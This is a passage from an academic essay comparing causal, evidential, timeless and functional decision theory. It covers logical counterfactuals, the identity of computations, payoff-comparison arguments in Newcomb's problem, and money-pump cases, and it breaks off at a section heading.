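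The method also needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical program. A more serious problem is that an agent that finds no proof takes the first action on its list. The search can fail whenever chance affects the outcome, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. To handle chance, the agent would need the probability of an outcome given that its program returns an action it certainly doesn't return, and ordinary probability theory leaves that undefined. The proof search therefore gives a definite answer in some deterministic problems, but not in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

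### Which computation is the agent?

Even with a theory of false suppositions, an agent would need to know where else in the world its output appears. Levinstein and Soares have the agent reason as if all instances of a decision function vary together, which leaves open what counts as an instance. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own algorithm in an opponent's code if that code were written in a different programming language or deliberately obscured.

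Near-copies make this harder. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs, an agent that recognizes the link expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that misses the link treats the opponent's action as fixed and defects, because defecting then yields 1 more whatever the opponent does. If the opponent matched the agent less than 75% of the time, defecting would be better even for an agent that saw the link.

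In 2010, Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it takes, in general, for another computation to depend on one's own. Yudkowsky answered, roughly, that it does if supposing different outputs for your own computation lets you infer something new about the other's output. Drescher replied with a case in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if exactly one of two statements is true: that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full, or that a certain remote digit of pi is zero. The agent sees the million. If it takes one box, it can infer that the digit isn't zero, and if it takes both, that the digit is zero. By Yudkowsky's test the digit depends on the agent's choice, so an agent who badly wanted the digit to be zero should take both boxes. Nobody can affect the digits of pi, so dependence has to require more than the ability to make such inferences.

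MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which computation a physical object performs. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 2 + 3, ours shows 5 and the foreign one shows –5. The foreign calculator computes a different function if its minus sign means "negative", but the same function in a different notation if the sign marks positive numbers. MacAskill argues that nothing in the machines determines which function it computes, and that the same is true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of it. Whether FDT recommends taking one box or both then depends on how the simulation is interpreted. He adds that a looser standard for sameness would count too many processes as running the agent's algorithm. If some process in the US economy happened to share the algorithm's structure, the agent would have to imagine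 the economy changing along with its choice.

Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT who commented on MacAskill's essay, accepts that a good account of computation should not have the second consequence. He thinks everyone needs facts about which computations are running, whether or not they accept FDT, for instance to decide whether an organism is suffering. This need gives him a reason to expect an answer, but doesn't provide one.

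*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, quoted the calculator example again. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an Alignment Forum post from July 2026, tries to do without a definition of sameness. The agent starts from the action that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that match its own decision process once it relabels their inputs and outputs. To find them, it uses ordinary methods such as comparing code or testing both processes on many inputs to see whether they diverge. The two calculators match after relabeling, whatever the minus sign means. The agent departs from CDT only if it expects to gain by treating the match as real, and it weights that gain by the probability that the match is real.

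In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent expects to two-box and so thinks the closed box has a 10% chance of being full. CDT's baseline is then $101,000. Let r be the probability that the predictor runs a process matching the agent's own. One-boxing is worth r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $100,000, which exceeds the baseline once r is above about 0.11%. The proposal thus replaces a question about the identity of computations with one about probability. It also helps with another of MacAskill's complaints, that FDT must switch abruptly from two-boxing to one-boxing as a crude physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor. Demski had already pointed out that any rule that maximizes expected utility switches abruptly when one option overtakes another.

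This is probably the most usable version of the theory, and it handles the cases of the minus signs and the US economy. But it still relies on the impossible supposition, even though, according to the post, it needs no theory of one. When the agent evaluates a match, it assumes that choosing its own response also sets the matching process's response, even for responses that neither will give. Tests can show that two processes agree on every input anyone has tried, but not what one would have returned if the other had returned something different on the same input. The proposal also makes the right action depend on the agent's skill at finding matches, as acknowledged in the post.

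### Supposing something possible

Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Such an agent could have existed, so this supposition may be false but is not impossible.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea. If the winning lottery number was 12, someone who says "if the winning number had been 7" is supposing that a different number won, not that 12 is 7. Similarly, "if my decision algorithm had returned A" can be about whichever algorithm the agent would then have had. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, argues that this reading still yields the verdicts that FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem and in cases like the chewing-gum case. The agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain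 which function it runs and certain that it would run that function whatever its output. Few people are in that position, but a machine that can read its own source code might be, and Kocurek notes that the original motivation for FDT was to guide such machines.

The change would narrow TDT's scope. Suppose two programmers who have never met write programs that compute the same decision function, and the programs play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. A TDT agent that knew this would treat both outputs as changing together. If one program instead supposes that it is a different kind of agent, nothing follows about the other program, because a stranger wrote it. Even a copy would share the imagined difference only if that difference began before the copying, and not if it began afterwards.

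TDT would also no longer be about outputs if its agents asked what would follow from their being a different kind of agent. They would be comparing kinds of agent, which is how the causal theorist described TDT all along. This gives Yudkowsky and Soares a reason to keep the harder supposition, besides their view that switching to a different function gains nothing.

The harder supposition may still be usable. Schwarz objects that it would make an agent's probabilities incoherent, since the agent would remain certain of axioms that rule it out. Kocurek answers that a theorist can distinguish the agent's "not" and "and" from the theorist's. The agent may use these words in nonstandard ways under the supposition, while the theorist's description of its probabilities still obeys the usual rules. Philosophers also have other accounts of impossible suppositions, including some that rank impossible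 worlds by similarity to the actual one. Kocurek's answer seems a good reply to the charge of incoherence. But Kocurek leaves it to context which reinterpretations are reasonable, and different choices could favor different actions, so the answer doesn't determine what an agent should conclude.

### Conditioning on the output or intervening on it

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, suggested a version of TDT without surgery. For each strategy, which assigns an action to every possible input, the agent provisionally adopts the axiom that its own program is equivalent to that strategy. It then recomputes all its probabilities, including those of mathematical statements it hasn't proved. After comparing the strategies, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

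Dai's agent needs no graph, so nobody has to decide which computations are upstream of which. It also isn't misled by Drescher's case, because it evaluates a strategy without first updating on its observations. Before it sees the full box, the agent can't infer anything about the digit of pi from taking one box.

But conditioning, unlike surgery, also lets the agent draw conclusions about what led to its output. Soares and Fallenstein describe an EDT agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays disrupted its circuits. Conditional on taking the better action, it has probably been damaged and would pay to have itself reset, so the better action looks worse than it is. Soares and Fallenstein warn that conditioning on a program's output could bring such problems back. Demski reports some progress with logical induction, a method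 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. In 2019, however, it gave him only a conditional rule that is closer to EDT and agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, keep the intervention and locate it more precisely. A mechanised causal graph pairs each ordinary variable with a second one that fixes how the first responds to its causes. For an act, the second variable is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the rule to the act and, through the predictor's method, to the prediction. If R is the rule and U the utility, an FDT agent picks the rule r that maximizes:

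FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

Unlike CDT, FDT therefore intervenes on the rule instead of the act, and leaves out what the agent has observed. These two differences are enough for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even with an ordinary physical graph. But for the predictor to read the changed rule, someone would have to physically change it before seven o'clock. On this reading, the agent at eight repeats the calculation that CDT would have made at six.

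In a physical graph of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both agents' rules come from the same source code, but changing one agent's rule doesn't change its twin's, so an agent that intervenes on its rule still defects. To get cooperation, MacDermott and colleagues use a "logical-causal graph", in which the intervention changes how the source code behaves wherever it runs. They say that they have no theory of this kind of causation, and that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could discover such a graph from observation and experiment. For practical purposes they suggest conditioning on the decision rule instead, which requires only statistics. They think this disagrees with FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined.

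### Whether causal decision theory has the same gap

Demski replies to MacAskill that CDT is no better off, and cites Yudkowsky's manuscript for the point that a causal theorist also takes the causal structure of a problem as given. Soares and Fallenstein agree that CDT is underspecified. Someone has to decide which of a machine's transistors make up "the agent's action", and that is difficult if the agent runs on several machines, or if some actions take so much computing that the hardware might overheat. Demski adds that if physics is ultimately mathematics, supposing a different physical act may also mean supposing something mathematically false. He suspects that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself would more easily learn that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers.

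Neither theory supplies the graph it needs, but the gap is smaller in CDT. MacDermott and colleagues describe how to fill it in principle, by finding agents similar to oneself who face the same problem, assigning them acts at random in a way the predictor could not foresee, and recording what they receive. There is no matching experiment for outputs, because an experimenter can't make a given program return something other than what it returns on a given input. If she rewrites the program, she is testing a different one. Demski's robot would learn from experience that its moves and the simulation's always agree, but a causal theorist can accept that without treating both as up to the robot.

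Causal theorists still have work to do on agents that can prove facts about their own actions, and Soares and Fallenstein are right that it can be hard to draw a boundary around an act. But people know what it would mean for a causal graph to be correct, and they don't know this for a graph of logical dependence. This problem matters least for exact copies and faithful simulations, where everyone who accepts TDT's kind of graph would draw it the same way and TDT yields a definite action. When the agent faces a perceptive human predictor, or an opponent who reasons only somewhat like the agent, the recommendation depends on how closely someone judges the two computations to be linked, and TDT does not yet include a rule for making that judgment.

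## Payoff comparisons and what each side counts as winning

When a predictor is accurate because she models how people reason, TDT gives a definite recommendation in Newcomb's problem, and people who follow it go home with far more money than people who follow CDT. Many one-boxers think this is enough to decide between the theories. Their argument takes its nickname, "Why ain'cha rich?", from the title of a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, who defended two-boxing. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price restated it in 2012 on behalf of EDT. With one premise spelled out, it goes like this:

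1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box receive more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone who understands the problem, including CDT agents, can see this in advance.
3. So CDT agents choose an option that foreseeably does worse.
4. It is irrational to choose an option that foreseeably does worse than another available option.
5. So CDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem.

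Causal theorists accept the first two steps but object that "does worse" changes meaning between the third and the fourth. The phrase could mean that people who choose the option end up with less than people who don't, which is true of two-boxing. It could also mean that a person who chooses the option ends up with less than she would have had by choosing differently. The fourth step is hard to deny on this second reading, but causal theorists think two-boxing leaves each person $1,000 better off than one-boxing would have.

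Yudkowsky is impatient with this sort of reply. He thinks it is wise to value winning above having a defensible theory, just as scientists value truth above being scientific. So if naive reasoners keep getting more money, a theorist should first ask which decisions make money, then look for the principles behind them. Two-boxers can agree that the point is to get money, but they disagree about which comparison shows who is good at getting it.

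### Rachel and Irene

Gibbard and Harper drew a different conclusion from the one-boxers' wealth. If someone predicts behavior well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. On this view, the predictor is like someone who pays people to believe that the sky is green. Those who can't believe it miss out on the money, but they aren't wrong about the sky. Lewis replied in 1981 that two-boxers didn't turn down a million, because they never had the chance of one. The money was there only for people predicted to take one box.

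The philosopher James Joyce gave this defense its best-known form in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes at length. A psychologist has paid $1,000,000 into the account of anyone he expects to refuse a further $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and is not. Rachel explains that the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses. Joyce argues that Rachel can admit she does, because she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. Given those options, Rachel would have taken the $1,000 on top of the million.

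Yudkowsky objects that Rachel's envy is oddly specific. She wishes only that she were one of the people who refuse the $1,000, and she is able to refuse it. She doesn't envy Irene's genes or even her way of reasoning. By contrast, a gum-chewer who carries the gene for throat abscesses may envy people without it, but she doesn't wish that she decided differently, since avoiding gum would only increase her risk.

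This shows that Rachel's situation differs from the gum-chewer's, but not that refusing would have helped her. Whether it would have depends, as the dominance argument did, on whether the forecast stays fixed when we imagine a different choice. Joyce's dialogue shows that a causal theorist can admit to envy without contradicting herself, and Yudkowsky's objection shows what she envies, but neither settles that question.

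### The two standards

The two sides can both say that rational agents win, because they mean different things by it.

Under CDT, an agent wins if it does at least as well as it could have done with any of the options it actually faced. This comparison, like CDT's formula, holds fixed whatever the act can't causally affect.

Under TDT, an agent wins if its decision-type has the best expected payoff, compared with what agents of other types receive. A decision-type is the sort of choice an agent makes in a given decision, such as "takes only the closed box".

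The table shows both standards in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time:

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average for agents who choose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

A causal theorist compares the rows within each of the first two columns, and two-boxing has the higher payoff in both. A TDT follower compares the rows in the last column, where one-boxing has a much higher payoff. Both standards concern expected results, so winning the lottery doesn't make buying the ticket rational.

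### Which problems are a fair test

Payoffs can be a misleading guide to rationality, as Yudkowsky's own example shows. In the Alphabetical Box, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in box A only if it expects the agent to choose by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. An agent who takes box A after calculating that this is the best choice finds it empty. Alphabetizers do very well, but Yudkowsky denies that this makes alphabetizing rational or shows any defect in weighing consequences, since the predictor is prejudiced in favor of one way of thinking.

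Yudkowsky therefore needs a rule for deciding when lower payoffs count against an agent. He concludes that a poor historical record isn't enough, and that what matters is the mechanism that assigns outcomes to agents. Suppose that everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who chose vaccine B were ill for a month. If everyone who chose B happened to carry a gene that makes it dangerous, and B causes only a day of illness in everyone else, then people without the gene who know all this are foolish to choose A.

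Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of problem. In an action-determined problem, the mechanism depends on nothing about the agent except acts it has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, the mechanism may also depend on the agent's decision-type, including for a decision the agent has yet to make, but not on the agent's genes, name or method of reasoning. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because the mechanism uses the agent's decision-type at seven o'clock, to determine whether the box is filled, and again at eight, to determine which boxes the agent takes. It isn't action-determined, because the agent hasn't yet acted at seven. The Alphabetical Box is neither, because two agents who take the same box for different reasons can receive different amounts.

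Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since "what the agent did" can always be rewritten as "the sort of choice the agent makes", but the reverse is not true. CDT agents do as well as any agent can on action-determined problems, and Gloria, the agent who one-boxes by comparing average payoffs, does so on all decision-determined problems. In a decision-determined problem, all agents with the same decision-type face the same probabilities of outcomes, so each decision-type has a single expected payoff. Gloria knows these payoffs and follows the decision-type with the highest, so no other agent can do better in expectation. Yudkowsky intends TDT as a general theory that reduces to Gloria's method when an agent knows the mechanism of a decision-determined problem.

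Yudkowsky uses a man named Randy to illustrate what he thinks CDT agents are missing. A brown button pays Randy $1,000. An orange button pays $10,000, but it also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due on Wednesday. If Randy ignores the deposit when deciding, he presses the orange button and ends up $991,000 worse off than if he had pressed brown. Yudkowsky thinks CDT agents make a similar omission in Newcomb's problem, because they know that their decision-type influences what goes into the box but don't let this knowledge influence their decision.

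The analogy is only partly convincing. Pressing the orange button makes the deposit disappear, so Randy is applying CDT badly if he ignores that effect. A two-boxer, however, leaves out the link between her decision-type and the prediction because she thinks her act at eight o'clock doesn't affect the prediction.

### Whether the choice of class assumes the answer

Gloria succeeds on decision-determined problems because of how Yudkowsky defined her, and the CDT agent likewise succeeds on action-determined problems by definition. Neither result shows which class to use as the test. Yudkowsky calls a problem "fair" if doing poorly on it would reflect badly on an agent's rationality, so anyone who calls Newcomb's problem fair in his sense has already rejected the two-boxers' defense. He claims to have shown that causal theorists will wish they were Gloria, and he leaves the reader to judge whether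 this makes them irrational.

Yudkowsky has independent reasons for preferring the larger class, decision-determined problems. In these problems, agents who make the same decisions get the same payoffs, however they reason. This weakens Gibbard and Harper's comparison with a bribe for irrationality, since the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't care how anyone reasons. The larger class also covers more real situations, because people read one another's faces and voices and treat others according to what they expect them to do. Yudkowsky argues that CDT gives the wrong expected values even if other people's treatment of an agent depends on its disposition to a degree of only 0.0001, though the error will usually be too small to change what the agent does.

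A causal theorist can answer that a problem may treat all methods of reasoning alike and still offer people different options. Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Those with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, and those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Yudkowsky could exclude the dinner because, unlike Newcomb's problem, it rewards people for the theory they endorse and not for what they choose. But Schwarz's complaint is that the guests had different menus, and players in Newcomb's problem also have different options, since some have a million dollars in front of them and others don't.

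A causal theorist could also define fairness her own way, calling a comparison fair only when both agents face boxes with the same contents. Two-boxers would then always finish $1,000 ahead. One-boxers would rightly object that this definition assumes the answer. Yudkowsky's definition has the same weakness, because he holds agents responsible for their decision-types, while a causal theorist thinks a decision-type is part of the agent's circumstances once the predictor has read it.

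Yudkowsky's class of fair problems has also widened. In 2010, a mechanism could refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. His later definition, in *Fair problem class*, lets payoffs depend on an agent's "choices and policies", and a policy covers what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. The wider class suits TDT's successors, which choose whole policies, and the argument for Gloria doesn't cover all of it. The change may be an improvement, but it suggests that the standard of fairness has developed along with the theories and doesn't test them independently.

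### Betting on baseball

If higher average payoffs show that a theory is right, they should do so whichever theory produces them. In 2008, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a betting case in which EDT does badly. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, Mary must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose.

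If the predictor tells an EDT agent that she will win her bet, she expects to gain $2 by backing the Red Sox or $1 by backing the Yankees. If it tells her that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. She therefore backs the Red Sox either way, and over many games she loses an average of 70 cents per game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1). A CDT agent considers how likely each team is to win, which her bet can't affect. As long as she keeps the Yankees' chances at 90%, she backs them every time and gains an average of 70 cents per game. If Gloria compared the average results of people who always back the same team, she would also choose the Yankees.

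Ahmed and Price replied in 2012 that the example was subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius had averaged over the wrong set of bets. The second objection is that Mary has already heard the predictor's message when she bets, so we should compare her only with people who have heard the same one. Among those told they will win, people who back the Red Sox get $2 and people who back the Yankees get $1. Among those told they will lose, the Red Sox backers lose less. EDT agents end up poorer overall because they are told they will lose before 90% of their bets.

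This is very like what Rachel says to Irene. Both replies group people who face the same situation and compare their choices, and the supposedly foolish choice does better within each group. Ahmed and Price can point out that Mary knows what the message was, whereas a player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what is in the closed box. So EDT holds fixed what the agent knows. CDT also holds fixed unknown things that the agent can't causally affect, such as the contents of the box. TDT lets the contents vary with the agent's output. Each theory's supporters can justify their own grouping only by using their theory.

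### Equal opportunities

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who has just one-boxed on a game show, and Chloe, who has two-boxed. A program named Newcomb predicted their choices from brain scans. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier round in which both boxes were transparent. Another contestant, Fred, saw $1,000,000 in one box and left the $1,000 in the other. Erica thinks Fred was wrong to leave it, though he finished richer than she did in that round. She explains that she and Fred had different evidence, so they weren't making the same choice. Chloe can then reply that she and Erica weren't given the same opportunities.

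Erica's standard is the average that people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires would earn if they made the choice over and over. This gives one-boxing its usual higher average. Chloe answers that the comparison uses two different long runs, and that Erica's contains a full box much more often. She proposes to compare the choices within a single long run. Let CER(A | B) be the average return from choosing A in the situations that someone who chooses B should expect to face:

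CER(A | B) = Σ[K] P(K | B) · V(A, K)

Each K is a way things might be that the agent can't control, and V(A, K) is the value of choosing A if K holds. Erica calls two-boxing irrational because one-boxing returns more when each choice is judged in its own long run. Chloe calls a choice irrational only if the alternative would do better in the long run that the choice leads one to expect. By this standard one-boxing is irrational, because in the one-boxer's long run, where the box is full 90% of the time, taking both boxes would do better, bringing in $901,000 on average.

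Chloe's proposal makes "doing the best with one's opportunities" precise, but Erica finds a problem with it. In another round of the show, they had to choose between a black door and a white one. Newcomb's predictions were right 80% of the time, and the producers put $100 behind whichever door it predicted they would not choose. Someone who chooses black should therefore expect, on average, $20 behind the black door and $80 behind the white one. The reverse is true for someone who chooses white, so both choices are irrational by Chloe's standard.

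Chloe tries again by comparing strategies that can pick each door with some probability. If she is equally likely to pick either door, she thinks the money is equally likely to be behind either, so every strategy seems to earn $50 on average. Erica points out that Newcomb predicts the door Chloe actually picks, even if the process in her brain that picks it seems random. Chloe will find the money only 20% of the time, so she will really average $20. She eventually concludes that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth it creates over the long run, not the wealth it ends up with.

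Gallow thus gives causal theorists an answer when one-boxers ask what connection they see between rationality and success. The answer matters because a causal theorist who denied any connection would be in an awkward position. But it won't persuade someone who wants to be rich and doesn't care whether they created the wealth or merely received it.

Other causal theorists have turned the argument from riches against EDT. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He thinks this answers the original argument, and he constructs a new problem in which he says comparing payoffs soundly counts against EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes a case with a series of choices in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents. He gives such results little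 weight because, for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some cases.

Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript contains a simple example of equal opportunity, which he calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters randomly assign volunteers one of two sodas. Chocolate Soda gives people an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. Vanilla Soda does the same for vanilla ice cream, but its drinkers don't get the $1,000,000. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Among earlier volunteers, 90% of those who ate each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

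An EDT agent who applies those figures to herself expects $900,000 from eating chocolate and $101,000 from eating vanilla, so she eats chocolate. But half of any large group will get the Chocolate Soda whatever theory its members follow, so a group that always eats chocolate will average $500,000 and a group that always eats vanilla will average $501,000. This comparison counts against EDT, and it is hard to dismiss because the random assignment gives everyone the same opportunities. It doesn't help us choose between CDT and TDT, since agents following either theory eat vanilla.

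In *Richness and rationality*, Bales (2018) argues that the original argument from riches leads to deadlock, and that a more recent variant doesn't break it. That seems right for Newcomb's problem. To break the deadlock, one side would need a case in which the other side's theory does badly by that theory's own standard.

### An offer that loses money

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, try to provide such a case against CDT. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no way of randomizing that she can't predict.

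Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains the $3 only if the seller's forecast was wrong, which has a 25% chance. Buying a box for $1 therefore loses him 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1), while buying nothing loses him nothing. An EDT agent declines for this reason, and so does a TDT agent if the seller's forecast depends on how the agent reasons.

A CDT agent buys a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or neither, which has probability p₀ + p₂. Box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box contains money with probability one half or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. Once he has bought it, he infers from his own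 choice that it is probably empty, and he values it at only 75 cents.

Rachel's defense, that $1,000 was the most she could have got, works less well here because this buyer could have kept his dollar. Buying box 1 fails Chloe's first standard. Over the long run, someone who buys it would have done 25 cents better on average by declining, and better still by buying box 2. But declining fails the standard too. Someone who declines should expect both boxes to be full at least 75% of the time, so buying one would have gained him at least $1.25 on average. Every option looks like a mistake once the agent expects to choose it, as both doors did in Gallow's game.

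In an extended version, the buyer knows on Monday that he will face the offer on Tuesday, and that the seller made her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so under CDT he should pay. He then loses 20 cents for certain, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a possible reply from causal theorists, that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. But the seller needs only a slight advantage over chance. If she guesses which box the buyer will choose with 55% accuracy, she can put $2.10 in the other one. He thinks at least one of the boxes is worth $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth 94.5 cents on average. People can be predicted better than chance. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played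 about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

A coin whose outcome the seller can't predict would help the buyer, but a CDT agent never strictly prefers to use one. CDT permits him to toss the coin only if he values the two boxes equally, and he could just as well settle ties alphabetically. The seller could also empty both boxes whenever she sees a coin toss, and a CDT agent would then avoid tossing.

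A causal theorist might instead say that such offers are outside the theory's scope and so are an unfair test of it. That would be odd, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which made CDT famous. Or she might accept the losses as a consequence of the agent's view changing over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice changes because the agent loses causal influence over the box once the predictor has examined him. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view changes only because he treats Tuesday's purchase as something to predict on Monday and as something to choose on Tuesday.

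Some modifications of CDT would help. If the buyer followed on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday, he wouldn't pay the 20 cents, but he would still lose money on the single offer. A more promising modification drops the requirement that he have exact probabilities. He could consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is probably empty, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then decline both boxes and would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

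Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It seriously damages the standard formula, and it is stronger than the original argument from riches because the losing agent could have walked away. But it does less damage to two-boxing. Dominance favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem but not buying from the seller, since the buyer loses his dollar if his box is empty. Someone who two-boxes only because of dominance can therefore decline the offer.

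### The submission game

TDT's supporters have had to face a payoff comparison of their own. In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described a game with three players. Two are TDT programs with different goals, and neither can rewrite itself. The contestant submits the third program, and the TDT programs read its code. The host then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without telling them whom they face. The payoffs are:

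| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

Suppose the contestant submits a CDT program. Each TDT program has an even chance of facing the other TDT program or the CDT program. It calculates that if it cooperates, the other TDT program will too and the CDT program will defect, so it will average 2.5. If it defects, so will everyone else, and it will get 1. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program earns 6 whenever it plays. If the contestant submits a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and it earns 5. So even a contestant who follows TDT should submit the CDT program. Dai concluded that a TDT agent playing the game in person would want to rewrite itself into something that defects.

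Yudkowsky answered that the game is outside the class for which he had claimed success. The TDT programs respond to how the contestant's program decides as well as to what it decides, so different algorithms face different payoffs. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might defect against any CDT program, to discourage people from submitting one. The CDT program would then earn 1, and submitting a TDT program would be better. Whether the TDT programs could make this threat effective depends on who "moves first" in a logical sense, which Yudkowsky listed as an open problem.

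Dai tried to remove these escape routes. In one revision, the host builds the TDT programs after the contestant has submitted hers and writes the submitted code into their assumptions. Yudkowsky replied that the TDT programs might still infer that someone had chosen a defecting program on purpose. He compared the CDT program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it, which sometimes does better than a TDT agent but isn't more rational. He saw that a defender of CDT could make the same reply about Newcomb's problem, where a piece of cardboard reading "take only box B" does better than a CDT agent. So he asked who writes the card. The contestant chooses a defecting program because she has worked out how the TDT programs will respond to it, so he thought she was reasoning as TDT does while insisting that her own choice came first. He concluded that the real issue seemed to be TDT's lack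 of an account of logical order.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, returned to the problem with a larger group, in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas without seeing one another's code. LDT ("logical decision theory") is his general term for TDT, FDT and their relatives. With Dai's payoffs and an opponent drawn at random from the other 99 players, each LDT agent averages about 4.95 from cooperating and would get 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT agent defects and gets 6.

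One of Yudkowsky's answers is that CDT deserves no credit for getting 6. A slightly different logical agent, which didn't think its choice was linked to the others' choices, would also get 6, and it would still one-box in Newcomb's problem. He also argues that the tournament is unfair. He imagines a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days ago, someone bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output was to pick up that bill. The LDT agent leaves the bill there, and the CDT agent takes it. The CDT agent considers this a fair test because the bomber is long gone and anyone can take the money, but Yudkowsky thinks the two agents face different consequences for the same output. Likewise, only the LDT agent in the tournament has opponents who mirror its choice.

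Yudkowsky nevertheless accepts that the orphanage example technically refutes advocates' claim that logical agents end up rich on every problem that CDT counts as fair, and on others too, so that an agent would lose nothing by giving up CDT. He also accepts that the tournament looks like a natural situation in which a CDT agent could come out ahead.

His second answer is a version of Rachel's. The LDT agents do as well as they can given the opponents they face, and the CDT agent is richer because its position is better. Jaime Sevilla Molina made nearly the same point in a comment on that page, arguing that an LDT agent in the tournament gets about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting, so it isn't losing. A defender of TDT can say this, because according to TDT the agents do face different consequences. But the defender then accepts that an agent can choose correctly and still end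 up predictably poorer than one that follows a different theory. The defender therefore can't use the one-boxers' wealth alone to show that two-boxing is a mistake, and has to argue that Rachel, unlike the LDT agents, was wrong about which options she had.

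## Whether a good disposition makes the acts it produces rational

A one-boxer who can't show that Rachel had better options can try a different argument. Rachel admits that she would have been richer as the kind of person who refuses the $1,000. Under CDT, she should even have turned herself into that kind of person if she had had the chance before the psychologist made his forecast. If it is rational to be someone who refuses, refusing may seem rational too. For Newcomb's problem, the argument goes like this:

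1. Before the predictor examines her, it is rational for an agent to acquire a disposition to take one box.
2. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational to take one box, even after the predictor has filled it or left it empty.

Causal theorists accept the first step. The second is the transfer principle, which states that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts it produces. Any defence of one-boxing that starts from the advantages of being a one-boxer needs this principle or something close to it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a version of it in their "argument from precommitment", where they claim that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted to it.

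The principle is about having a disposition, which is different from binding oneself. An agent who has irrevocably bound herself at six o'clock has no choice left to make at eight, but an agent who only has a disposition can still decide whether to act on it.

### The hitchhiker and the toxin

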